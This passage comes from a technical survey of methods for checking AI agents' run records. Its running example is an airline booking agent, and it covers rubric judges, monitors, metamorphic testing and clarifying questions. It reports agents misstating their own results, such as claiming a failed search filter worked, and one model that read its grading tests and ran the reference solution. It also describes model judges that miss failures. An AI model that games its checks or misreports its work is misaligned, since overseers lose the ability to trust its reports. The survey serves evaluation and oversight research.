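Rewarding only the outcome more than doubled the share of correct moves but made the written analysis worse. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in school arithmetic. An agent's success rate can therefore rise without its traces becoming more reliable.

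Agents' traces also contain claims that a program could check. For example, it could check "B has no paid seat" against the booking table. interwhen already compares some such values with tool results while the agent is running. But there is no equivalent of a chess engine for checking most of what an agent writes, and even a true claim may not be the reason for the action that follows it.

Liu and colleagues report that process reward models often work well for choosing among finished solutions to multi-step problems, but that their advantage over outcome scores is less clear when used as the reward in training. They also find that many reward models do worse on unfamiliar subjects and formats. This seriously limits their use for an airline, whose run records look nothing like mathematical proofs. Most work on run records therefore uses a general-purpose model told what to look for.

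### Reading a whole run against its own instructions

An agent's instructions already contain many rules, although usually in ordinary language. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, built AgentPex to extract those rules and check run records against them. A language model reads the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools and lists four kinds of rule:

- how the agent must respond, including when it must ask for confirmation;
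- in what order it must do things;
- which tool calls must never follow one another;
- which values each tool accepts.

The model may list only rules that the text states explicitly. From the customer's request it also derives a predicted plan, which is the sequence of tool calls it would expect, and a predicted end state. Separate model judges then compare the run record with each list and give scores from 0 to 100. Each judge has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and the judges with weight 3 count as critical. The total is

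S = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores),

so good marks elsewhere can't hide a serious failure. GPT-5 mini did both the extraction and the judging.

Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-bench runs by agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all old models now. One airline run resembles the duplicate booking. A customer, Sophia, has seven reservations and suspects that some clash. The agent looks up all seven, lists the clashes and offers to cancel. Sophia names two reservations, and the agent cancels both and tells her about the refunds. The benchmark gave this run the full outcome score of 1.0.

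AgentPex agreed about the outcome but gave the run 85 out of 100, because it found three kinds of deviation:

- four remarks that were subjective or too polite, such as telling Sophia that her itinerary "now makes more sense";
- four messages that combined text for the customer with a tool call, which the instructions forbid;
- no second look at the reservations after the cancellations, which the predicted plan included.

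Sophia would hardly object to the remarks, and she wouldn't notice the combined messages, although the airline may have a technical reason for the rule. Skipping the second check did her no harm because both cancellations had worked. But if one had failed silently, the agent would still have told her it had worked. Of the three deviations, only the skipped check suggests how the agent might treat other customers. It is also the only one that didn't break an explicit rule, since the check came from the model's predicted plan.

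The score doesn't reflect this order of importance. The judge of the response rules took off 15 points for the four remarks, all for style, and because that judge is critical, its score of 85 became the total.

The same problem affects the totals for all runs. Of 58 Claude runs with a full outcome score, 48 (83%) had at least one procedural violation. That sounds alarming, but the counts by type look different:

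| Deviation | Instances | Possible harm to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Text and tool call in one message | 449 (Claude) | Usually none |
| No check after a change | 30 (Claude) | Hears that a failed change has worked |
| Sum done without the calculator tool | 11 (Claude) | Wrong amount, if the sum is wrong |
| Subjective remark | 7 (Claude) | None |
| No identity check before a change to the account | 7 (o4-mini) | A stranger can change her bookings |

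The seven missing identity checks matter more than the 449 combined messages. A developer who ranked the models by number of violations would miss this. Sharma and colleagues recognise that people may stop reading warnings if most are trivial, a problem known as alert fatigue, and suggest separating mandatory rules from advisory ones. Someone at the airline has to make that distinction, because the agent's instructions use the same tone for both.

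AgentPex can't replace a check on the end state. Its score for the response rules averaged 56.9 on runs that failed the benchmark and 70.2 on runs that passed. In a random pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run has the lower score 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Flagging every run scoring below 65 catches 48% of the failures. These comparisons provide little evidence about whether the procedural flags are correct, because the benchmark's outcome score doesn't cover procedure.

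### Writing a rubric for a run

A rubric turns one broad question, "was this run acceptable?", into several narrow ones. Rosset and colleagues developed the Universal Verifier, a judge for agents that use websites, over 32 rounds of changes. They estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the improvement, and they describe several ways rubrics written by a model go wrong.

Some rubrics contain phantom criteria, which are requirements that are not part of the task. One task was to find a live music event and then songs by the artists on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information and web links, so an agent that had done everything the user wanted lost points.

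Other rubrics deduct points for the same mistake several times. In one task, an agent had to find the longest surname among the members of two bands and report that man's net worth. The agent chose Timberlake, but the correct answer was Kirkpatrick. The improved rubric deducts points for that choice but still gives credit for the net worth, because it was correct for Timberlake.

A third problem is that when a model writes and applies the rubric in the same call, it tends to write criteria that the run it is judging already meets. Rosset and colleagues therefore have a model write the rubric from the task alone, before any model sees the run.

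Some criteria apply only if a certain event occurs. A shopper might ask for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if there are none. The rubric needs a criterion for each case, but only one can apply. The Universal Verifier marks such criteria as conditional, and once the run is over, it leaves out those whose condition never arose. The process score is then

r = (points earned on applicable criteria) / (points available on applicable criteria).

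Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, use a similar rule to train agents. Their judge marks each criterion as pass, fail or not applicable, and a run with p passes and f fails gets the reward

R = (p − f) / (p + f).

Suppose the airline's rubric has five criteria, one of which is "if a refund request times out, check whether it went through before sending another". In a run with no timeout, the agent meets three of the other four, so the reward is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Counting the timeout criterion as a pass would raise the reward to 0.6 for behaviour that never took place, and counting it as a fail would cut the reward to 0.2.

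Leaving the criterion out is fair to the agent, but it can mislead whoever reads the score. A run that passes all five criteria gets 1.0, and so does a run that passes one criterion when the other four never applied. The second run contains no evidence about timeouts, so developers should see the list of untested criteria next to the score. A model also has to decide whether the condition arose. If it misses a timeout that the agent handled badly, the score leaves out that mistake.

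Gandhi and colleagues have a model write the rubric partly from the runs themselves, which seems to go against the warning from Rosset and colleagues. The model first proposes criteria from the task, then adds more after reading each of six attempts at it. All the criteria then apply to all six attempts, so a mistake found in one attempt is checked for in the others. The system drops any criterion that every attempt satisfied, which removes lenient ones. The Universal Verifier also returns to the run after the rubric is complete, in a separate search for side effects, so both systems start from the task and use the run to add possible failures.

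The DRACO judge also identifies the steps behind each verdict. If it cites step j for pⱼ passed criteria and fⱼ failed criteria, that step's quality is Qⱼ = pⱼ/(pⱼ + fⱼ). Training mainly reinforces the high-quality steps in runs that did better than the other attempts, and mainly discourages the low-quality steps in runs that did worse. Developers can therefore score single steps without a known answer or a separate process reward model.

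The agent completed 69.4% of AppWorld's standard test tasks before training and 85.3% after. Training on AppWorld's own tests, without a rubric, gave 80.0%, and training with a fixed rubric that gave no credit for single steps gave 81.1%. AppWorld's tests also graded the final results, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents trained with rubrics cause fewer of the side effects that those tests miss.

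### How often judges accept the wrong runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compares model judges with human experts. The experts labelled 1,302 runs by four web agents on five benchmarks, recording whether each run succeeded, whether it had side effects and whether the agent repeated actions without making progress. Two experts labelled each run in a subset, and they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

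The most precise of the 12 model judges used GPT-4o. Its precision, the share of accepted runs that the experts also accepted, was 69.8%, and it accepted 83.1% of the successful runs. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs. For example, one check rejected a full sentence naming the right national park because it expected only the park's name. The model judges more often made the opposite error of accepting failed runs.

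Those judges used models from 2024 and early 2025. Rosset and colleagues tested judges with newer models on CUAVerifierBench, which they released in 2026. The benchmark contains 140 runs labelled by in-house experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. The team compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, and also tested the older judges with GPT-5.2. The table gives false acceptances as a share of failed runs and false rejections as a share of successful runs.

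| Judge | In-house set: false acceptances | In-house set: false rejections | Outside set: false acceptances | Outside set: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

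On the in-house runs, switching to GPT-5.2 mostly made the two older judges stricter. The Universal Verifier wrongly accepted fewer runs than either of them, and it rejected fewer good runs than they did with GPT-5.2. It selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, which takes about 65 model calls for a typical run.

By Bayes' rule, a pass from the Universal Verifier on the outside set multiplies the odds that a run is acceptable by 0.69/0.08, or about 8.6. A pass from the original WebVoyager judge multiplies them by 0.88/0.60, or about 1.5. If only 5% of an agent's runs are acceptable, as on the invented hard task, a pass raises the probability to 31% with the Universal Verifier and 7% with the WebVoyager judge.

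The best figures warrant caution, partly because Rosset and colleagues developed the Universal Verifier on the in-house set. The verifier's error rates and accuracy on that set also imply that the set contains only about 60 failed runs. Even if the verifier rejected all 60, the upper bound on its false acceptance rate would be about 5%. The same calculation gives roughly 18 successful runs in the outside set, so the 31% represents only five or six runs.

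The outside annotators also judged every run twice, before and after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. Their agreement with the verifier, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Of the 34 outcome judgements that changed, 31 went from success to failure. The Porsche run shows that some of these changes were justified, but others may have happened because the verifier's explanation sounded convincing, and kappa doesn't distinguish the two. The table's error rates for this set are much closer to those from the second round than to those from the first.

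Human labels can also be wrong without any influence from a model. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had marked as successful and judged eight of them to be failures. Some of the disagreement probably comes from a stricter standard of success. But if about a quarter of the runs marked as successful are doubtful, small differences between judges' scores on that benchmark are weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

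### Finding the step that went wrong

Deciding that a run failed is easier than finding the cause. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 run records from agents that researched questions or fixed software, and experts marked 841 errors in them. In one of these errors, the agent wrote that it would call its search assistant, but its code only printed the request. Models had to find each error and categorize it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, scored 11% for getting both the location and the category right.

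*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, also from 2025, sets a narrower task in its benchmark, Who&When. The records come from failed runs by several cooperating agents, and a model must name the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) compares ways of reading the record, each under four test conditions:

| Way of reading | Right agent | Right step |
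|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 51–55% | 4–14% |
| One step at a time | 26–35% | 7–26% |
| Repeatedly halving the record | 30–52% | 7–24% |

A model judge is better at identifying which agent caused a failure when it reads the whole record at once, but it is usually better at finding the step where the error occurred when it reads the record piece by piece. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can name the right agent and still point to the wrong step.

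These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to turn each step into numbers, and a smaller trained model then looks for the anomalous step. It reports significantly better results on Who&When than earlier methods that prompt a language model, at lower cost. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also accepts an answer within a fixed number of steps of the right one. This tolerance suits a developer, who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but it is less suitable for training, where penalising a neighbouring step may discourage something the agent did well.

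Some of the difficulty is that the question is ambiguous. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Two careful people could still label the duplicate-booking run differently, since the mistake step could be the cancellation of A or the earlier step at which the agent decided not to ask. The second refund is a separate mistake with its own cause.

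These benchmarks also use runs already known to have failed. A judge that finds the faulty step in 25% of them may do worse on a mix of good and bad runs, where it must first detect that something is wrong.

### Shared mistakes, persuasion and omissions

Critics object that a judge and an agent built on similar models may make the same mistakes. If the agent takes "fine, I suppose" for consent, a judge with similar training may too. The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different model family, but several judges can still miss the same errors, as Iyengar found with wrong answers to mathematics problems.

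Gandhi and colleagues directly tested the extreme case, in which a model judges its own runs during training. On AppWorld's standard tasks, the self-judged agent reached 81.1%, compared with 85.3% when GPT-5.4 was the judge. On banking tasks that it hadn't trained on, the self-judged agent did slightly better, with 21.1% against 20.4%. Self-judging was therefore still useful. The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of using a judge from a different model family, because GPT-5.4 is probably also the more capable model.

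A judge may also rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and accepted the run. In another experiment, they gave a GPT-4o mini judge only the agent's actions and reasoning, with no view of the web page. Its precision was 60.7%, compared with 64.5% when it also saw the final screenshot, so this judge evidently based its verdicts mostly on the agent's account.

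Requiring evidence for each criterion is a good answer to this problem. The Universal Verifier scores every criterion twice, once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots. If the two scores disagree, the screenshots take precedence. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluator that can also inspect the computer after the agent has stopped. If the task was to export a report as a PDF, the run record shows that the agent gave the export command, and the evaluator can then check that the file exists and open it to see whether its contents are right. It must give its evidence and remaining uncertainty for every criterion. In the airline example, a judge would have to look up booking C before accepting the agent's statement that the other bookings are unchanged.

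A judge that gives evidence for each criterion can still miss a problem that no criterion covers. A rubric that a model derives from the request and the airline's instructions leaves out whatever they leave out, and AgentPex's rule extraction does so by design. A judge can also look for unrequested changes without a criterion, as it did with the shopping cart. This ability makes model judges attractive, but they have done poorly in tests of it so far. In AgentRewardBench, a GPT-4o mini judge found 71% of the runs with side effects, but only 7% of its warnings were correct, or about 13 false alarms for every correct warning. The action reviewer that Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested on desktop tasks also let most of the failures through. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and newer judges may do better, but developers shouldn't rely on one for this without testing it.

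The airline could run such a test on its own records by having people label a few hundred runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They would mark consent, side effects and the final outcome separately. The airline could then calculate the judge's error rate for each condition and use the judge only where that rate is low enough. If the judge recognises consent reliably but misses cancelled return flights, a database comparison should check the flights instead. But annotators can't label a condition when the record lacks the information to decide it. If the agent cancelled B without asking and the passenger never mentioned her paid seat, neither the annotators nor the judge can know whether it cancelled the right booking.

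## Comparing many runs

Suppose an agent is cancelling one of a passenger's bookings, and nobody at the airline knows which she would rather keep. The agent's choice still shouldn't depend on the order in which the database lists the bookings. If it cancels B when the order is A, B, C but cancels A when the order is B, A, C, a developer can tell that something is wrong with how it chooses, even without knowing the right choice.

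The main argument for comparing runs is that people often can't say what an agent should do in a particular case, but can say how its behaviour in one case should relate to its behaviour in another.

Comparing runs can also reveal gaps in the written conditions. Suppose the developers run the duplicate-booking request ten times in a simulator. The agent cancels B six times, cancels A three times and stops to ask the passenger once. All nine runs with a cancellation and a refund meet both written conditions, so a program that checks those conditions passes them all. The developers can see from the differences between the runs that their conditions don't specify which booking to cancel.

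### Voting on answers and plans

The simplest way to compare runs is to take a vote, as in self-consistency, a method Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022. A model works through the same problem several times, with some randomness in its wording, and the most common final answer is chosen. The reasoning can differ between attempts because the vote counts only the answers.

Voting across runs favors the model's most common answer, so it helps if that answer is right. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 is right 85% of the time. But if the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority of 25 is right 15% of the time.

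Plans are harder to vote on than short answers. Two good plans may differ in the order of booking lookups or the wording of a question, so they rarely match exactly. The developers first have to reduce each plan to features they can compare, such as which booking to cancel, how many refunds to issue and whether to ask the passenger first.

Voting on each feature separately can produce a plan that nobody proposed. Suppose a passenger with three bookings, A, B and C, asks an agent to cancel the two that clash with her work. One plan cancels A and B, another cancels A and C, and a third cancels B and C. Each booking appears in two of the three plans, so a vote on each booking would cancel all three. Picking a whole plan is safer, for instance the one that most resembles the others.

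The features also have to preserve the differences that matter. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts what agents do into 10 kinds of action and 46 narrower ones. In run records from two agents that fix software, "executing" made up 29.5% of one agent's actions and 17.3% of the other's. The labels are useful for comparing how the agents work, but they would be too coarse for the airline, because cancelling A and cancelling B would both count as executing.

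### Relations between inputs and outputs

Metamorphic testing changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output responds as it should. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ and an agent f, a metamorphic relation has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

Under a metamorphic relation, if the inputs are related by Rᵢ, the outputs must be related by Rₒ. The original input is called the source and the changed one the follow-up. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe such a relation as a necessary condition for correctness. A violation therefore indicates a fault even if nobody knows the right output for either input.

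For the airline, let c(list) be the booking that the agent cancels when the database returns that list. Two useful relations are:

| Change | Required relation | Agent that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Swap A and B in the list | c(A, B, C) = c(B, A, C) | One that always cancels the second booking listed |
| Add D, an unrelated trip next month | c(A, B, C) = c(A, B, C, D), and D stays as it was | One that always cancels the newest booking |

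The agent in the first row cancels B from the original list and A from the reordered one. The agent in the second row might cancel B at first, because B is newer than A and C, but cancels D once D appears. In both cases the original run could look sensible.

Neither relation would catch an agent that always cancels A, loses the flight home and pays two refunds, because it does so with every version of the list. A relation that requires the output to change could catch part of this failure. If the developers move the paid seat from A to B, the agent should switch from cancelling B to cancelling A. But this relation assumes the passenger wants to keep the paid seat, which is the kind of assumption the first two relations avoid.

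An agent's randomness complicates the comparison. If the agent cancels B 70% of the time regardless of the order, two runs will disagree 42% of the time. The developers therefore need to run each version many times and compare how often the agent cancels B.

### Real violations and false alarms

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier papers and implemented 36 of them. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on four language tasks, including answering questions about a passage. On average, the models' outputs broke the relation in 18% of the tests.

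The researchers then examined 967 of these violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. They had drawn three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so rarely broken relations counted as much as frequently broken ones. The share of real faults among all violations could therefore be higher or lower. The models are also old now, and the tasks involved single answers, so the figure is more useful as a warning about false alarms than as an estimate for agents.

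The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the input too much or too little. One simulated misspelling turned a question about the capital of Chile into one about its "apitpul", but the relation still required the same answer. Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, and a program that expects a single answer treats "son" and "successor" as inconsistent.

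Repeating the test doesn't remove such errors. Cho and colleagues reran the violating tests nine times. Only 21% of the real faults appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input. Reporting only the violations that recur every time would therefore miss most of the real faults and include nearly half of those false alarms.

A better remedy is to make changes that provably preserve the meaning. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show how easily rewording can alter it. "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car, but "my vehicle has four wheels" does not. They instead rewrite the logical formula behind a sentence using laws of equivalence, then translate the result into ordinary language. "All birds can fly" becomes "anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Their audit of a sample of reported violations suggests that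 few were false, although the translation can still introduce mistakes.

The airline's two relations mostly avoid these problems. A program can reorder the list without changing the passenger's message, and the comparison is between booking numbers. But the first relation would be invalid if the passenger had written "cancel the second one".

### Testing whether an agent has got worse

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, combines metamorphic relations with statistical tests for agents that take several steps. The relations come in four families:

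- permutation, such as reordering the tools or documents given to the agent;
- perturbation, such as adding a little irrelevant text;
- composition, where one agent's output becomes another's input;
- known properties of the output, such as a required format.

The last family includes idempotence, which means doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. This would be a good test for the airline. If the passenger sends her request again after the agent has dealt with it, the agent should not cancel or refund anything else.

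AgentAssay also compares an agent before and after a change to its instructions, tools or model. Its verdict can be pass, fail or inconclusive. If the developers require a success rate of at least 85%, then 45 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive, because the true rate could still be below 85%. The same observed rate over 200 runs is enough for a pass.

To detect a fall in the success rate from p to q, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing it, each version needs about

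n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

runs. A fall from 90% to 80% takes 215 runs of each version. The formula also applies to the reordered list. Detecting that the agent cancels B 70% of the time with one order and 50% with the other takes 99 runs of each.

A sequential test can avoid many of these runs by stopping once the evidence is clear. Suppose the developers want to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, with the same two risks. Each success is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely at the higher rate. The test multiplies the ratios from all the runs and passes the agent when the product reaches 9.5. An agent that never fails passes after 20 runs. Each failure lowers the product, so an agent that sometimes fails needs more runs to pass.

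In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing needed 22 runs where a fixed design used 100. Every run in the comparison succeeded, so this is close to the best possible result for an agent that passes. The runs were also short. In the larger part of the study, they averaged 106 to 561 tokens, depending on the model, far fewer than a long agent run produces.

AgentAssay also reduces each run to 14 numbers, which describe features such as the tools used, the number of steps, the output length and the cost. Bhardwaj reports that tests on these numbers detected behavioural changes 86% of the time, while tests on the success rate detected none. But the success rate never fell, so the tests on it had no drop to detect. The study also hadn't yet introduced deliberate faults. The 86% therefore measures how often the tests detect changes in behaviour, which may be harmless.

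### Passing runs that behave differently

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents do on the computer. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records from outside which commands the agent runs, which files it opens and which hosts (other computers on the network) it contacts. If the agent starts a script, its own run record may contain only a single command, but AgentSpy also records the files the script opens and the hosts it contacts.

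To compare two runs, a and b, AgentSpy calculates each resource's share of the activity of its type. If p(r) is the share for resource r, the similarity for that type is

sim(a, b) = Σ min(pₐ(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(pₐ(r), p_b(r)).

The result is 1 if the runs use the same resources in the same proportions and 0 if they have none in common. The overall score is the average of the results for commands, files and hosts.

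In one task, the agent had to find the invented references in a bibliography. Its first two runs contacted these databases of publications:

| Host | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossref | 145 | 125 |
| OpenAlex | 15 | 30 |
| Semantic Scholar | 15 | 20 |

Each run made 175 contacts, so the counts can replace the shares in the calculation. The similarity is (125 + 15 + 15) / (145 + 30 + 20) = 155/195, or 0.79. A third run also searched Bing and DuckDuckGo, and its commands had a similarity of only 0.36 to those of each of the first two runs. All three runs passed the task's nine tests.

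The full experiment covered 77 tasks and three recent models, with three runs of each combination. In 88 combinations, all three runs passed the tests. Two of the researchers independently read AgentSpy's reports on these 88 and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 (18.2%). In 15 (17.0%), at least one run passed without using some or all of the written instructions and helper scripts that came with the task.

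Some of these findings are serious. On six tasks, one model read the tests that would grade its work, and on two it ran the benchmark's reference solution instead of working out the answer. Other findings are more debatable. The researchers counted the web searches in the bibliography task as unrelated activity, but searching the web for a suspicious reference seems like a reasonable way to check it.

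The figures also don't show how many of these problems a comparison between runs would have revealed. On the bibliography task, another model opened only one of the 14 guidance files in all three runs, so comparing those runs would not have revealed that it ignored the rest. The researchers could see this because AgentSpy separately reports what share of the guidance each run used.

In the airline example, comparing commands, files and hosts would not be enough to tell the runs apart. An agent that cancels booking A and one that cancels booking B may contact the same booking system the same number of times. The developers would also have to compare booking numbers.

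### Predicting a violation from past runs

Past runs can also help while a new one is in progress. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain from earlier runs and warns when a violation becomes likely. A Markov chain is a set of states with probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the current state.

Suppose that the developers divide the airline agent's runs into three states:

- L: the agent is looking up bookings or talking to the passenger;
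- P: it has prepared to cancel a booking that she hasn't confirmed;
- V: it has cancelled that booking, which is a violation.

In past runs, the agent was in state P 50 times. It went back to L 25 times, stayed in P 5 times and moved to V 20 times. These counts give the second row of the table, and the first row comes from the same kind of count.

| Current state | Next L | Next P | Next V |
|---|---|---|---|
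| L | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| P | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The probability of a violation within two steps is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 from L and 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44 from P. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor would let the agent continue in L and warn as soon as the agent entered P.

A rule that blocks unconfirmed cancellations would also prevent this violation, and more reliably. An early warning is more useful when the agent needs several steps to return to a safe state, or when blocking the last action would leave a task half finished.

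The prediction depends on the chain's states and the recorded runs, and somebody still has to define a violation. If none of the recorded runs lost a return flight, the chain would give that outcome a probability of zero. The estimate of 0.4 is uncertain, since 20 cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 54%. The chain can account for withdrawn consent only if that is one of its states.

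### When every run makes the same mistake

Runs of the same agent share its training, its instructions and its view of the task, so they can agree on something wrong. Cho and colleagues could measure how often this happened because their tasks had known answers. In about 27% of their tests, the model answered the source input incorrectly but the relation still held, usually because the model made a similar mistake on the follow-up. In only about 10%, the source answer was wrong and the relation was broken, so the relations missed roughly seven in ten of the wrong source answers.

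Relations that require a change help here, because an agent that always does the same thing will break them. Developers can also compare runs by different models, although the earlier results on model judges suggest that different models often share mistakes too. It is better to combine comparison with a different kind of check. If the agent deletes the flight home in every run, the runs will agree, but comparing the database before and after a single run will show the deletion.

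Disagreement between runs is often harmless. For example, an agent may look up the payment before the booking in one run and after it in the next. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that a low similarity score may mean that the task has several good solutions or is poorly defined. They treat the score as a reason to inspect the run, which seems right. For automatic verdicts, developers should compare only features that ought to be the same in all acceptable runs, such as the number of refunds.

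### Repeating what can't be undone

An agent can't cancel a real passenger's booking ten times to check whether it picks the same booking each time. Before deployment, repeated runs are usually done in a simulator. AgentSpy starts each run from the same saved image of the virtual machine, so no run inherits another's changes. An airline could do the same with a copy of its database, but the copy would have to behave like the real system. If the real system cancels the return flight along with the outward one and the copy doesn't, no simulated run will reveal the problem.

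With a live request, the agent can write several plans before it carries out any of them. The airline would give it only lookup tools while it plans, then compare which booking each plan would cancel. The plans can't show how the agent would respond to a later surprise, such as a refund that times out, but they include the choice the passenger cares about most.

Every extra run or plan costs money. The AgentSpy experiments on repeated runs used about two billion tokens and 65 hours of agent time. Bhardwaj estimates that testing each new version of an agent on 50 scenarios, 100 times each, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. Sequential testing and reusing recorded runs of the old version as the baseline both reduce this cost.

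AgentAssay can also check metamorphic relations on recorded runs without using extra tokens, but only if the records contain both the source and follow-up runs. Real passengers rarely send the same request twice with their bookings in a different order, so the airline would have to create most of these pairs itself.

A system could reserve multiple runs for requests where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse. For the duplicate booking, ten plans might split as the simulated runs did, with six for cancelling B, three for cancelling A and one for asking the passenger. A vote would choose to cancel B, but the six plans show only what the model tends to do, not what the passenger wants. The split is a good reason to ask her before cancelling either booking, and even ten plans for cancelling B wouldn't prove that she agrees.

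## Asking the person who set the task

The airline cannot use a rule, a database check, a model judge or repeated runs to find out whether the passenger would give up A's paid seat for B's more flexible fare.

People who favour asking argue that this situation is common, because much of what a request leaves out is a preference or a permission. Permission doesn't exist until the person gives it, so even a model that predicted the passenger's reply perfectly wouldn't have her consent. Her answer also makes the other methods more useful. Once she has written "cancel B and leave the rest alone", the airline has a postcondition and a frame condition that a program can check against the database.

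### When a question is worth its cost

A question takes the passenger's time and delays the task, so an agent shouldn't ask about everything. Let p be the probability that the agent gets the choice wrong if it guesses, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

p × L > c.

Suppose the agent would cancel the wrong booking with probability 0.3, at a loss of $200. The expected loss from guessing is $60, so a question that costs $5 is worth asking. If the airline can undo the mistake for $10, the expected loss is only $3, so the agent should act without asking and correct any error afterwards. The agent should ask if its chance of error is above c/L, where c is the cost of asking and L is the loss from an error. This threshold is 2.5% in the first case and 50% in the second.

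The loss is only $10 if somebody notices the mistake in time. If the passenger notices with probability q, the expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × (10q + 200(1 − q)). Even at q = 0.9 this is $8.70, so asking is again the better choice. Guessing is better only if she notices more than 96% of such mistakes.

The probability p is harder to estimate than the loss, because even ten identical plans wouldn't show what the passenger wants. The airline could estimate p by counting how many of the passengers it has already asked wanted to keep the booking that the agent would have cancelled.

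### How often agents ask

Agents can apply this rule only if they notice that something is missing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested this by deleting information from complete tasks. A language model divided each task's instructions into segments and labelled each one as part of the goal, the constraints, the inputs (such as which file to use) or the context (such as which team should get a report). The researchers then removed one or two segments and ran agents on each incomplete task several times, to see whether they always failed, sometimes succeeded or reliably worked out what was missing. They kept 285 of these incomplete tasks. In some runs, agents could question a simulated user, a model that had the full task and answered only questions about the deleted parts.

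The table shows results for 100 variants from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. A task counts as a success if at least one of three runs succeeded.

| Model | Complete task | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
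| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The scores without questions are low partly because of how the variants were selected, since agents had failed every trial on half of them. The gains from asking are more informative. They are large, but none of the four models matched its score on the complete tasks, even though the simulated user always had the answer.

The same model can ask often in one setting and rarely in another. On software faults from SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81%, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet gained nothing from being allowed to ask, but it already succeeded on 79% of the variants, so asking rarely isn't always a flaw. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the rates have probably changed.

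Developers can influence how often an agent asks questions by adding a sentence to its instructions. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions in 300 runs. When they told it that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266. Its average score for partial progress was 39.3% without questions, 56.0% with the busy user and 64.9% with the waiting one. The first 124 questions gained about 0.13 percentage points each, and the next 142 gained about 0.06 each. This fits the decision rule, because an agent that asks about the most important gaps first gains less from each further question. Pu and colleagues didn't measure how much a question burdens a real person, so their results can't show when an agent should stop asking.

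The AM-Bench runs also show how often agents ask when a task is ambiguous rather than incomplete. In one ambiguous version, Huang and colleagues changed a request for the number of lines in a file into a request for a "suitable" summary. They recorded whether agents asked for information or permission, but nobody replied. To estimate what replies would have achieved, they scored each run in which the agent asked as the average success rate of the same model and harness on the complete task.

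| What the task lacked | Runs that asked | Success | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

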